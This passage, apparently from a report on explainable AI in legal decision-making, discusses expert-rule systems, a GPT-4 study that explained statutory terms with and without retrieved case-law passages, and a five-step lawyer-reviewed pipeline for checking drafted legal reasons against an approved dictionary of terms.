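The legal experts who saw FÆRDXEL were sceptical at first and worried about biased data, incorrect explanations and wrong conclusions. Once they understood how it worked, they became enthusiastic and suggested that police, prosecutors, judges and citizens could use it. They mainly complained that users had to enter the facts in a formal language. Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup don't say how many experts took part or report an error rate.

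They also tried the system on one court case, where it reached the same conclusion as the judge about which laws the defendant had broken. But most of the trial was about which facts the evidence proved, and the system can't help with that. Someone also has to enter "the defendant is not following the instruction" as a fact. In the detention case, the equivalent input would be "the reasons were not relevant and sufficient", which is the question the Court has to decide. Expert-written rules therefore work better for tax and traffic law than for open standards.

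Developers can also attach expert rules to a model that doesn't use them. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) do this for images in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*. Their system, FLUENT, detects features such as pollen on a bee's hind legs, then picks the expert rule that best fits these features and the classifier's answer. It accounts for how often each detector makes mistakes. Unlike the Spanish term lists, the rules can also require a feature to be absent.

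The researchers say that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. On photographs of bees, the answer implied by the rule was 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier's own answer for all 12 image models they tested. One classifier was right 99.7 per cent of the time, but the chosen rule gave the right answer only 85.8 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.967. A lawyer who sees a well-written rule beside a prediction should therefore ask whether the rule produced the prediction. If the two conflict, the software should say so.

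### Explaining statutory terms with case law

A language model that writes legal reasons also needs information about what the terms in a statute mean. This information can come from its training, or the software can supply passages in which courts explain the terms.

*Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on 42 terms from American federal statutes, such as "navigation equipment". GPT-4 used each approach to write a one-sentence explanation and a longer one of about ten sentences for every term. Two legal scholars, both co-authors, compared the 84 pairs without knowing how the systems worked. They preferred the explanations based on case law overall, and never rated the other version as more factually accurate.

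Without the passages, GPT-4 produced text that looked excellent, but the scholars could not find some of the cases it cited. Although most of the citations were real, GPT-4 had often invented the contents of those cases. When GPT-4 had the passages, the scholars found no invented or misrepresented cases.

But some errors remained, because the software had supplied unsuitable passages:

- One came from a dissenting opinion.
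- Another came from a very old case that a later court had overturned.
- Some discussed the same term in a different statute.
- Many came from state courts, although the term was in a federal statute.

The study also tested the approach under unusually good conditions, using only the best 1,853 passages from a collection of 26,959 sentences that people had already graded by how well they explain a term. *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Savelka and Ashley, 2021) describes the grading. For "common business purpose", for example, a sentence saying that common ownership is not enough is useful, but one that only names the term as the third part of a test is not. Eleven law students graded the sentences, and two people with law degrees checked them with good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79).

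A real tool has to find the useful sentences itself. On a measure where 1 means that the first ten results are in the best possible order, a ranking model given both the term and each sentence scored 0.69, and random order scored 0.43. GPT-4 would probably have made more mistakes with less suitable passages. Each term had only one reviewer, so we can't tell from the study whether another scholar would have agreed.

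### A pipeline for checking drafts

A dictionary can avoid many of these retrieval errors if an expert has approved each definition and its sources. Besides the details in the earlier record, an entry should state the legal provision, the exact passage that supports the definition, whether it comes from the majority opinion, and when someone last checked that it is still good law. The software can then use the dictionary in five steps:

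1. **Retrieve.** It fetches the approved entries for the legal provision at issue.
2. **Draft.** The language model writes its reasons from the case file and those entries.
3. **Check.** The software looks for legal terms that are missing from the dictionary, that a lawyer has rejected, or that belong to a different provision. If a separate classifier made the prediction, the software also compares the draft with the terms that influenced the classifier most.
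4. **Refer.** It sends each mismatch to a lawyer, along with the sentence and the entry.
5. **Update.** The lawyer corrects the draft, changes the entry or reports a fault in the model.

If the draft in the detention case mentions a "flight risk" but the dictionary has only "risk of absconding", the lawyer adds the new phrase as a variant. If the draft uses "reasonable suspicion", the test for an arrest under Article 5(1)(c), as though it were enough to justify three years in detention, the lawyer corrects the draft and adds a warning to the dictionary entry. If the classifier relied on the prison's name but the draft doesn't mention it, the lawyer reports a fault, and nobody should use the draft as an explanation of the prediction.

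Checking terms can't replace checking the argument. The false claim that detention for more than two years always breaches Article 5(3) contains only approved terms, so it would pass the third step. A lawyer still has to apply the six checks for written explanations.

The pipeline should need less of the lawyer's time as the dictionary improves. In an invented example, 500 drafts produce 180 mismatches: 110 harmless variants, 45 drafting errors and 25 faults in the model. At five minutes each, they take 15 hours to review. Once the variants are in the dictionary, a similar batch would produce about 70 mismatches and take about six hours. If the developer also corrects the model, the 25 faults should become rarer, but they should not disappear from the log just because the terms no longer appear in the drafts.

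A mistake in the dictionary can affect more drafts than a mistake in a single review, because every later draft may repeat it. A second lawyer should therefore confirm any change to a definition. The software should also record which version of an entry each draft used, so that when a court changes the law, someone can find the drafts that relied on the old definition.
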